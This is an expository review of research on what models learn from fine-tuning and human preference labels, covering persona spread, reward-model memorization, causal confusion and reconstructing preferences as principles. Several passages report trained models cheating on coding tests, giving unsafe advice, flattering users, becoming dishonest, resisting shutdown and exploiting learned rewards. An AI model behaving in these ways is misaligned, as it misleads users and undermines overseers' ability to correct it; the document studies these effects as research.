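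When a model learned a behaviour under a prompt further from the default, the behaviour stayed more closely confined to that prompt. The correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to the default, spread widely.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether training under one prompt carries over more to other prompts when the model's replies under that prompt are closer to its default replies. They trained a model to reply under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, then taught it to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt. Without the first step, the model cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under the training prompt than under others, and adding that step eliminated the difference.

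Penalizing changes to the model's default replies during training can also narrow the spread. One model learned to mention goblins under the "helpful assistant" prompt and did so in 39.4% of its replies under other prompts. With the penalty, that rate fell to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. The penalty supplied information about how the model should behave under other prompts, which the bird names lacked.

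*Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports that when models were trained on harmful chat data with strange system prompts, the bad behaviour stayed narrow. One Bayesian reading is that a strange prompt offers another explanation for strange answers, so the answers are weaker evidence of how the assistant behaves in general.

Zhao and colleagues borrowed the goblins from a real case. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained with a reward that turned out to favour replies mentioning goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in others. The habit was largely confined to Nerdy replies, but it did spread beyond them. During training,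 mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI also found goblins in the data for a later model, so some of the spread probably came from reusing the models' own replies as training examples.

### Predicting the spread

How far a behaviour spreads can be quite regular once someone has measured it in other models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users in one domain, then measured how often they did so in others. For each pair of domains, the rates roughly followed a line:

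Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. With illustrative values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe advice on 84% of medical questions would do so on about 54% of home-repair questions. A model at 50% on medical questions would be at about 31% on home-repair questions.

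Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method by fitting the lines on some models and predicting the rates of a model they had left out. The predictions explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. The method needs measurements in both domains, so it can't predict spread to a subject that nobody has tested.

Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* similarly tried 29 learning schedules and found none that improved broad behaviour without worsening the fit to the training data.

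The choice of which layers to train made more difference. When Mukherjee and colleagues measured how unsafe medical advice spread to home repair, the slope was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. Developers might want the steeper slope for safety training, which can generalize too narrowly. For flattery, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and the rate was about the same in new domains as in the training domain.

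Predicting a side effect just by reading the data is harder. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 6,575 small datasets that each caused an apparently unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if in the 19th century. They showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers, who chose from a list of eight behaviours. Many datasets caused several of the eight, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

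| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the data caused | Named the behaviour the data was meant to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did well on the looser measure partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused. Ye and colleagues also searched for data with surprising effects, so ordinary data should be easier to judge. But the problem does occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

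The datasets were selected by their effect on one small model, yet 72% had the intended effect on all five other models tested. This suggests that different models have similar priors about the same data. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect other language models had predicted correctly, and 53% for datasets whose effect none of them had predicted. Associations that many models share would make an effect both easier for other models to predict and more likely to recur in them.

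### Inferring a speaker instead of a principle

A model trained on value labels may therefore learn what kind of speaker would give the preferred answers, rather than the principle behind them. Suppose the truthful replies in the labeller's 1,000 pairs mostly sound like a cautious academic. "Answer as a cautious academic would" then fits the labels about as well as "prefer the truthful reply", and it would also do well on new pairs of the same kind. But an academic also has a tone, tastes and perhaps political views, about which the labeller expressed no preference.

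The clearest evidence that models pick up more than the content is another experiment by Graham and colleagues. They wrote scientifically accurate answers to 100 food-safety questions, then rewrote them in the voice of a wellness magazine without changing the content. GPT-4.1 trained on the rewritten answers became more credulous about medicine, history and the weather, and its score for resisting users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on the plain version had a slight opposite effect, so the credulity must have come from the tone. The slanted economics answers also had a weaker effect when written in ChatGPT's usual tone, perhaps because that tone is evidence that the speaker is still the same assistant.

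The inferred speaker can be quite specific. A model trained on snobbish answers about classical music moved to the right on some subjects and to the left on the environment. Graham and colleagues don't yet know the mechanism, but they say their models seem to adopt particular personas instead of becoming purely right-wing.

A persona can't explain all of the results. The right-trained models also preferred to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise, and a conservative economist would have no reason to prefer either. Some of the generalization seems to come from associations between words, and models trained on preference labels could generalize through those associations too.

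Most of these experiments trained models on written answers. Preference labels might work differently, because a reward model outputs a score instead of text. Still, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found that training directly on selected preference pairs could make a model more sycophantic even when the pairs looked unrelated to flattery. To detect such effects, developers need diagnostic cases on subjects the labels don't cover, such as political questions for a model trained on truthfulness labels.

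## What reward models learn from human preference data

In the experiments with hidden weights, researchers wrote the rule themselves, so they could compare it with what the model learned. They have no such rule for the labels that people give to real chatbot replies. Other work tries to extract written principles from these labels. Researchers can also study how a reward model uses the labels by finding the pairs it gets right only because it trained on them and looking at what those pairs have in common.

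### Counterfactual memorization

The measure they use compares two situations for each pair:

memorization = P(right, pair in the training data) − P(right, pair left out)

A preference pair's counterfactual memorization is how much more likely a reward model is to get the pair right when it has trained on that pair than when it hasn't. If the chance is 95% with training on the pair and 40% without, the pair's memorization is 0.55.

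A learner that follows the truth rule on the labeller's 1,000 pairs and stores the fifty slips as exceptions would get the other 950 pairs right whether or not it trained on them. Memorization would therefore be about 0 for those pairs and about 1 for the slips. A learner that prefers the longer reply and stores its exceptions would instead have high memorization on the 140 pairs where the labeller chose the shorter reply. The pairs a learner has to memorize therefore show which rule it applies to new pairs.

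Verhoeven and colleagues measured this on two public datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries talked to chatbots and rated each reply from 1 to 100, which gives 57,900 pairs of replies. The first replies in a conversation came from up to four of 21 language models, and later replies came only from the model whose first reply was rated highest. The English part of the second dataset, Community Alignment, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States. Each person chose the best of four replies, all written by the same model.

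The researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset, so that 20 models trained on each pair and five did not. They left out all of a person's pairs together, because a model might otherwise learn that person's tastes from their other labels. The models had 1 billion parameters each, and their accuracy was 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment.

To find out what the memorized pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each reply by 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' records about labellers and replies, and trained a small network to predict how strongly each pair was memorized. The network explained 39% of the variation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. Some of the rest is probably noise, since five models give only a rough estimate of how often a model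 gets a pair right when that pair is left out of its training data.

### What the reward models memorized

In both datasets, the pairs that reward models memorized most included those on which people had a strong preference. The stronger the preference, the better the models did on a pair after training on it. On PRISM pairs they had not trained on, the strength of the preference made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good learner would memorize the subtle or controversial cases and handle the obvious ones by rule. They suspect the cause is the Bradley-Terry loss, which a model can keep lowering by widening the score gap between responses it already ranks correctly.

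I would treat this finding with some caution. The loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, so training reduces it more by correcting those than by widening the score gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly. The set-up may also explain part of the result. For PRISM, the training loss included the gap between the two ratings. For Community Alignment, the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference from how much people agreed about the same replies. When people disagree about a pair, no single set of scores can fit all their labels, so accuracy on those pairs has to be lower even after training.

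The reward models also memorized facts about how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which language models had written the two replies. The reward models were not given this information, but they could infer it from each language model's style. Their ranking of the 21 language models was close to the users' ranking, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. The reward models did much worse on pairs where a usually unpopular language model had written the chosen reply, unless they had trained on those pairs.

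Favoring replies from better models makes sense because those models tend to write better replies. But it helps little in judging replies from a model outside the 21, and it can't help when one model wrote both replies. The reward models did worse on these same-model pairs, even after training on them.

In Community Alignment, where a single model wrote everything, information about the labellers was the second-best predictor. Most of the effect came from people with at most a secondary education. The reward models predicted these people's labels much less well when those labels were not in the training data. About nine in ten of these people had joined in a second recruitment round aimed at less educated participants. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics and conclude that the models had memorized the trait itself. But the group was only 14% of the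 labellers, so there is a simpler possible explanation. Its members may have judged differently from the majority, or less consistently, so that the models stored their labels case by case.

The third pattern is closest to the shortcut in the labeller's example. Length, complexity and compliance with the request affected the reward models more on unseen pairs than on training pairs. The models favoured long, compliant replies by default and had to memorize the pairs where a person had chosen a shorter reply or a refusal. In PRISM, the chosen replies in the most memorized pairs were brief, sometimes a single word. One would expect this from a learner that combines a length rule with a list of exceptions.

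Verhoeven and colleagues point out that these are associations. Unlike the designers of diagnostic cases, they did not rewrite replies to see whether the scores changed.

### Whether the model was too small

A reward model with 1 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and larger models are better at both memorizing and generalizing. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore repeated a reduced version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. The two models memorized largely the same pairs, and the same kinds of features predicted memorization in both. The larger model memorized slightly more but did hardly any better on unseen pairs. The researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

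The researchers also wanted to study memorization, so they trained the models for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. The extra passes increased memorization, but the researchers trained only about 2% as many weights as the model contains, which usually reduces it. The amounts they measured therefore probably don't carry over to commercial reward models.

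The evidence that reward models favor length and style is stronger, because much larger models do this too. On *RM-Bench*, the 70-billion-parameter reward model did little better than chance when the wrong reply had the richer style. The far smaller one trained on carefully filtered pairs still did well, so data seems to matter more than size. There is much less evidence on whether a large reward model would pick up something like a recruitment round.

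### Causal confusion

A learner suffers from causal confusion when it relies on something that accompanies the cause of a label instead of the cause itself. Researchers studied this general problem in robots before they looked for it in chatbots, and it was already known in imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's actions. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem "reward confusion" when it occurs while a system learns a reward, and compares it with a reinforcement learning result from the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

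Tien and colleagues, whose feeding robot moved the spoon behind a person's head, also found that irrelevant inputs make the problem worse. In another task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The learned reward agreed with 96.6% of held-out labels, but fast movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the training data. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin, and reached the target 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. It did better as the researchers removed more of the irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds.

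Hiding a relevant input can be just as damaging. The feeding robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe everything the labels depended on, but only 4% of the time when the reward model could not observe the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information hurt reward learning rather than the robot's ability to feed.

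Mistakes in the labels had a similar effect. Behaviour got much worse while held-out accuracy stayed high, and some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. More data and larger networks did not reliably help. In the itch-scratching task, an extra input directly indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch did help.

A reward model for text has the first two problems. Its input includes every irrelevant property of a reply, from its length to its use of headings. The input may also lack what the labeller cares about, because the text doesn't always show whether the reply is true.

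### Separate heads and implicit rewards

What a model learns from preference labels also depends on how it computes its score. The small layer that produces the score in a standard reward model is called a head. Direct preference optimization adds no such layer, but it still defines a score:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model writes reply y to request x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. Under this formula, called the implicit reward, a reply scores well if training made the model more likely to write it.

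Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two kinds of score using the same starting models, data and loss. They first worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other reply, assuming that the hidden states stay fixed. With a separate head,

change in score ∝ h(other reply) · [ h(chosen) − h(rejected) ]

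where h is the hidden state and the dot multiplies two states to measure how far they point the same way. The words of the reply matter only through the hidden state. A paraphrase of the chosen reply has a similar hidden state, so its score rises too.

For the implicit reward, the change also depends on whether the two replies contain the same words. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so if training makes "agree" more likely after "I", it makes "concur" less likely. A paraphrase that uses "concur" can then get a lower score even though it means the same thing.

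To test this, the researchers gave language models a series of statements and trained them to prefer four handwritten replies that agreed with each statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of score ranked the original replies perfectly, even for statements not in the training data. On paraphrased replies, the separate heads were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the implicit rewards systematically ranked the paraphrases backwards.

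The difference was smaller on ordinary preference data. The table shows average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Separate head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Replies paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
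| Mathematics | Same kind as in training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The separate head did better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed, but the implicit reward did better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. The analysis doesn't explain the second result.

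A model can evidently learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues tested this on routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the separate head, but the same model could not produce a single correct route. This result counts against an earlier explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards, which was that the model has to learn to write good replies as well as recognize them.

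Two systems that start from the same network and labels can therefore learn different rules, one closer to "prefer agreement" and the other to "prefer these words". A separate head does not protect against subtler shortcuts, though. Hidden states carry information about length and tone as well as meaning, and the reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues studied all had separate heads.

### Preferences that change with the request

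A default preference for long, compliant replies suits many people but not someone who asks for one plain sentence. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can favor other kinds of reply when a request calls for them. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. The language models then wrote a separate request to suit each reply. For a question about armed robbery, one request is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation that would suit teenagers at a community safety workshop.

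This design makes the scores easy to interpret. A reward model that ignores the request and always ranks the four replies in the same order gets exactly 50% of the comparisons right, because each pair of replies appears in two comparisons and each reply is the right answer in one of them. It also picks the best of the four exactly 25% of the time.

The best of the 24 reward models got 70.0% of comparisons right and picked the best reply 49.2% of the time. Its accuracy on comparisons is two fifths of the way from what a fixed taste would score to a perfect score, and its accuracy at picking the best reply is about a third of the way. A language model with 235 billion parameters did about as well when asked to rank the replies. Models trained by direct preference optimization did worse. One got 55.4% of comparisons right, slightly more than a fixed taste would, while a reward model from the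 same family with a separate head got 62.7%.

Zhou and Li also reworded each request in two ways. The best reward model ranked the four replies in the same order under all three wordings only 58% of the time, and the large language model did so 16% of the time. A model that had learned the rule "give people the style they ask for" should rank replies more consistently when the same request is reworded.

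The test covers unusual preferences only in a limited way, because the preferences concern style and the request always gives some indication of them. People whose values differ from the majority's usually don't explain this in every request, so reward models may serve them less well than these scores suggest. Language models wrote the requests and replies, so some requests may suit two replies about equally well.

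### Right features with the wrong weights

Despite these failures, a reward model might represent truth, helpfulness and safety well and simply give length too much weight. That would be easier to fix than a missing concept, because the model would only need to weigh the concepts it already has differently.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They took an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, kept its network fixed and replaced its single output with 19 heads. Each head learned to predict one kind of rating, such as truthfulness, code style or verbosity. A further small network reads the request and decides how much each head should count:

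score = Σ gᵢ(x) · [ rᵢ(x, y) − λᵢ · v(x, y) ], summed over the heads

Here rᵢ is the output of head i, gᵢ is its weight for request x, and v is the output of the verbosity head. The researchers subtract v because most heads were strongly correlated with it. They choose each λᵢ to remove the correlation on a reference dataset, but it may remain on other data.

On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the original model scored 83.6 and ArmoRM scored 89.0. On the subset of difficult chat questions, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. Both models had the same hidden states, so the information behind the improvement must already have been in them, and the original head used it poorly. But ArmoRM needed many more ratings to find the better weights, including separate ratings for qualities that ordinary preference labels combine.

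It is harder to establish whether each head measures the attribute it is named for, because the result depends on the test data. An informal audit tested the heads one at a time on HH-RLHF, a dataset that mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. The verbosity head scored the chosen reply higher in only 39% of pairs, and the helpfulness head did so in 43%. Even a perfect measure of verbosity would fall below 50% if people mostly chose the less wordy reply, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a head is broken.

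The audit then used HelpSteer2, in which people rated each reply separately for five qualities, to build pairs that differed mainly in one of them. On pairs that differed in verbosity, the verbosity head picked the wordier reply 95% of the time. On pairs that differed in helpfulness, the helpfulness head picked the more helpful reply only 67% of the time, and several other heads did better. So ArmoRM measures verbosity well, but its helpfulness score is mixed with other qualities. The good results may be partly because the heads for these five qualities were trained on HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Some of the audit's names for other heads don't match ArmoRM's list, so the results for those heads are unreliable.

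Reading a reward model's weights from its internals is not straightforward either. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined ArmoRM and another reward model, Skywork. The score is a sum of contributions from the network's components, so each contribution is easy to calculate. Nadaf compared these contributions with how much the score changed when a component's activity for the preferred reply was replaced with its activity for the rejected one. In one Skywork example, the last layers contributed most, but replacing their activity barely changed the score, while replacing that of part of the first layer changed it by 30 points. Across three examples per model, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so a component's contribution did not indicate its importance, at least in these few examples.

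Nadaf also found directions in the hidden states that correspond to concepts such as agreement and confidence, and added them to the hidden states to measure their effect on the score. Adding the "confidence" direction raised Skywork's score, but adding the "hedging" direction raised it almost as much. It would be odd for a reward model to favour both confidence and hedging for their own sake, so the two directions probably share some other quality that Skywork rewards. Researchers can therefore mislabel the feature responsible even when their experiment changes the score.

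## Whether human preferences follow a compact rule

A reward model can learn a compact rule from people's labels only if the labels follow one. The imaginary agents with five weights followed one because researchers built them to. One test for real people is whether a short written description can reproduce their choices.

### Compressing labels into principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turned this test into an algorithm. A constitution is a written list of principles meant to guide a model's behaviour or judgements. In constitutional AI, developers write the principles and a language model uses them to judge replies. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. It has five steps:

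1. Propose: a language model sees a pair of replies with its label and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Cluster: a second program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Deduplicate: the algorithm keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. Test: a language model applies each principle to each pair and votes for the first reply, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant.
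5. Filter: the algorithm drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

On the labeller's 1,000 pairs, "select the truthful reply" would match 950 votes and miss 50, for a net score of 900. "Select the longer reply" would match 860 and miss 140, for a net score of 720. Both would easily pass the filter, so the list would contain both the latent rule and the shortcut.

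Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on labels they had made from known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. With 30 labelled pairs, it often found principles close to the ones they had used.

Human labels are harder to test because a language model can predict many of them without a list. The researchers therefore reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a set of human judgements of replies to instructions. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels when it used its own judgement, and with 66% when it followed a list derived from 65 of them. The increase must have come from the list, because GPT-4o's own preferences mostly conflicted with the reversed labels.

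The method can show that the principles match the labellers' choices, but it can't show that the labellers used them. Findeis and colleagues also stress that several lists of principles may fit the choices equally well.

### What thirty principles reproduce

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using six language models. They kept 30 principles for each combination of model and dataset and compared several ways of turning them into a choice. A language model can read the whole list and decide, or a fixed procedure can combine the votes of the separate principles. Majority vote picks the option with the most votes, priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies, and a decision tree checks a few votes in sequence.

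They also tested a refined version of the algorithm that discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones based on cases where those principles succeeded and failed.

| How the principles produce a choice | Held-out choices reproduced, original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
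| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

A majority vote with the original principles reached 69.5% on the training pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On new pairs, nearly half of that advantage disappeared.

Some of the original principles were closer to entries in a lookup table than to rules. In one list for AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%). On average, the principles in that list were right on 88% of the training pairs they covered, but on only 59% of the test pairs.

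The lists are also long for what they explain. A description that gets 65% of choices right saves about 0.07 bits per label, or roughly 50 bits over 800 training labels. That is less than two bits for each of the 30 principles, and stating even a short phrase takes far more. At the same rate, a 120-bit rule needed about 1,800 labels to break even, so a list of 30 principles would need many thousands before it became the shorter description.

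Accuracy also does not identify the principles, because different lists can predict choices about equally well. Two language models each wrote a list for PRISM, and the lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices. One list favoured replies that show understanding of the user's concern and cover more subtopics. The other favoured replies that invite further discussion or give practical advice about cash flow. Clifford and colleagues picked these two lists because their accuracy was similar.

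### How often people agree

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the source of AlpacaEval's human labels, one person agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. At 65%, a list of principles predicts choices on such data about as well as another person does.

People agree more when one reply is clearly better. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that two experts agreed on 90% of comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama 2 13B, but on 79% when GPT-4 Turbo was compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ordinary users agreed with the experts less often, 73–83% of the time, mostly because some users made mistakes or missed factual errors.

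People don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of the pairs, with 74% agreement where their first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight.

Suppose each person has a fixed rule and departs from it at random with probability e. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then

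(1 − e)² + e²

This equals 0.68 when e is 0.2, so someone who knew the rule perfectly would predict only 80% of the labels correctly. The sample is small, and people could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. The pairs were also unusual, because only one reply in each drew on personal information. Even so, a large part of the gap between 65% and 100% may be inconsistency that no rule could explain.

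When people disagree about which reply is better, it is mostly for reasons other than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair of replies. The labellers clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. The preferred amount of detail played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs, errors in the replies in only 14% and 24%, and ambiguous requests in about a fifth.

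Pooled labels may therefore lack a single rule even if each person has one, which is an instance of the hidden-context problem. Reward models tend to obscure these differences between people. One large reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave its favoured reply an average 84% chance of winning when people agreed on a winner, and still gave it 76% when most people had called the pair a tie. The usual public release of one of the datasets also leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, which makes people appear to agree more than they do.

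A few rules might still suffice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) is mainly about language models, but it also fits its model to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a runaway self-driving car should sacrifice. The model assumes that each choice follows one of several rankings, and it estimates how many rankings there are and how often each applies. For the human answers, the estimate was about 2.6 effective rankings, on a measure where two equally common rankings count as 2 and an 80/20 split counts as 1.65.

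One ranking of the 50 kinds of people in the data takes about 214 bits to state and determines all 1,225 pairwise comparisons between them, so even three rankings would be a compact description. But the data combine many participants' choices, and the fit doesn't show whether different participants follow different rankings or each participant switches between rankings.

### Why a list is not yet a rule

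A list that contains both "select the truthful reply" and "select the longer reply" doesn't determine which reply to select in the hundred pairs where the truthful reply is shorter. Majority vote produces a tie. Priority vote follows the truth principle because that principle has the better record. A language model's choice depends on which principle it treats as more important. These methods can give different results from the same list, so the list alone isn't a rule for choosing.

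Clifford and colleagues compared a language model's choices with the majority vote on held-out pairs. The two agreed on 73% of pairs with the original principles and 78% with the refined ones. For the remaining 22–27%, the choice depends on something that isn't written in the principles.

A language model can use its own preferences where the principles leave gaps, so part of its accuracy may not come from the principles. Majority vote can't do this when it combines the votes, yet after refinement it was nearly as accurate as the language model. This suggests that the refined principles contain more of the relevant information than the original ones did.

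The meaning of each principle is also uncertain. When two language models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72% of the time for the original principles and 73% for the refined ones. When a single model applied the original principles twice, its two answers matched about 80% of the time. Random variation therefore explains much of the disagreement, but the models also seem to interpret the same wording differently.

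Principles often conflict in preference data. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) discusses earlier work that sorted labelled pairs by whether all relevant principles favour the same reply, the principles conflict, or none is decisive. A large share fell into the last two groups, where the labeller has to use discretion.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that constitutions for AI often contain principles that clash, such as reducing long-run risk to humanity and respecting people's independence. Courts have established ways of settling such clashes, but AI developers mostly lack them. The paper proposes having a language model interpret a rule in 12 different ways, then rewriting the rule until the interpretations agree more often.

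Rules of interpretation can reduce discretion but probably can't eliminate it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who pointed out that these rules also use general terms that need interpreting.

The length of a rule for combining votes depends on how it is written. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among d principles. For 29 principles that is at least 16,384 end points, although "count the votes" is a short instruction. A priority rule for the same principles needs only 59. A learner biased toward small trees will therefore tend to find a priority rule even when the labellers weigh all the principles together.

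### Named dimensions with weights

A weighted sum settles conflicts between considerations by giving each one a numerical weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues used this form in "From Weights to Words" (July 2026), taking the dimensions from the reasons a language model gave for possible choices. The dimensions include moral integrity, social harmony and respect for tradition for moral dilemmas, and emotional depth, humour and suspense for films. Each dimension has a description of both ends. "Privacy", for example, runs from actions that involve public exposure to actions that protect personal boundaries.

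The method estimated ten weights from each participant's 20 choices. Among people who only made choices, the named dimensions predicted held-out choices more accurately than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas (153 people) and 6.8 points for films (152 people). They also did at least as well as the ten dimensions that capture the most variation among the options. The named dimensions captured only about 15% of that variation, so most differences between dilemmas or between films seem to matter little to people's choices.

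When participants could accept or reject what the model had inferred from each choice, accuracy rose by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not rise for films. People who chose films still preferred the corrected summary of their tastes, so a person's approval of a stated rule is weak evidence that they follow it.

A single set of weights can even predict the preferences of people whose choices were not used to fit it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model to compare replies on 12 features, such as unwarranted assumptions about the user, and fitted one weight to each feature. The weighted sum predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among new participants, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the replies directly. By the same reasoning as before, the 74% repeat rate for strong preferences implies a ceiling of about 85%, so the weighted sum captured much of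 what was stable in these choices, but not all of it.

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) goes further, concluding that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. Its method extracted criteria from 1.5% of a preference dataset, and the rest of the data added little. But a language model may run out of new criteria to propose whether or not the labellers use the ones it has proposed. People can also use the same criteria but weigh them differently, as the disagreements about length suggest.

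### Moral judgement without principles

Philosophers have long disputed whether moral judgement follows principles at all. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. In his view, a person can judge each case well by seeing which considerations matter there and how.

Dancy's main argument is holism about reasons, the view that a feature can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. For example, someone who has borrowed a book normally has a reason to return it to the lender. But if the borrower learns that the lender stole it from a library, then on Dancy's view the borrower has no reason to return it to the lender, not even one that the library's claim outweighs.

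If Dancy is right, a weighted sum has the wrong form, because it gives each feature the same weight in every case. Clifford and colleagues' refined principles allow for some variation. One favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity".

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism is compatible with principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts. Dancy accepts that this is possible but thinks it would be a remarkable accident if a finite set of such principles covered every case.

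Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a different objection in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). They start from the widely held view that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in a way describable without moral terms. People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and largely understand each other. If right acts shared no descriptive pattern, the examples wouldn't guide people in new cases. They conclude that there must be a pattern, and that learning a moral term consists in picking it up.

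The objection resembles the no-free-lunch argument, with acts in place of preference pairs.

Particularists answer that people can learn from examples how to judge new cases without learning anything they could state as a principle. Dancy replies that a concept may work through resemblance to typical cases, as when people recognize a game without a definition of "game". John McDowell had argued earlier that the acts a moral term covers may seem to follow no pattern to anyone who doesn't share the concerns behind the term. Cruel acts, for example, may have only their cruelty in common, with no compact description in non-moral terms.

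Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that resemblance to typical cases is itself a pattern. This seems right, but the pattern need not be compact. Copying the label of the most similar known case works whenever similar cases tend to have the same label, but it may require storing a great many cases. A neural network with billions of weights that predicted moral judgements perfectly would satisfy their argument without containing any principle that a person could use. The argument therefore shows that moral labels aren't random, but leaves open whether they follow a short rule or a very large patchwork.

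### The complexity of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, holds that human values have a pattern, but that no short program or handful of principles captures it. This view is known as the complexity of value. Evolution gave people many separate drives, such as curiosity, friendship, play and a sense of fairness, and none of them explains the rest.

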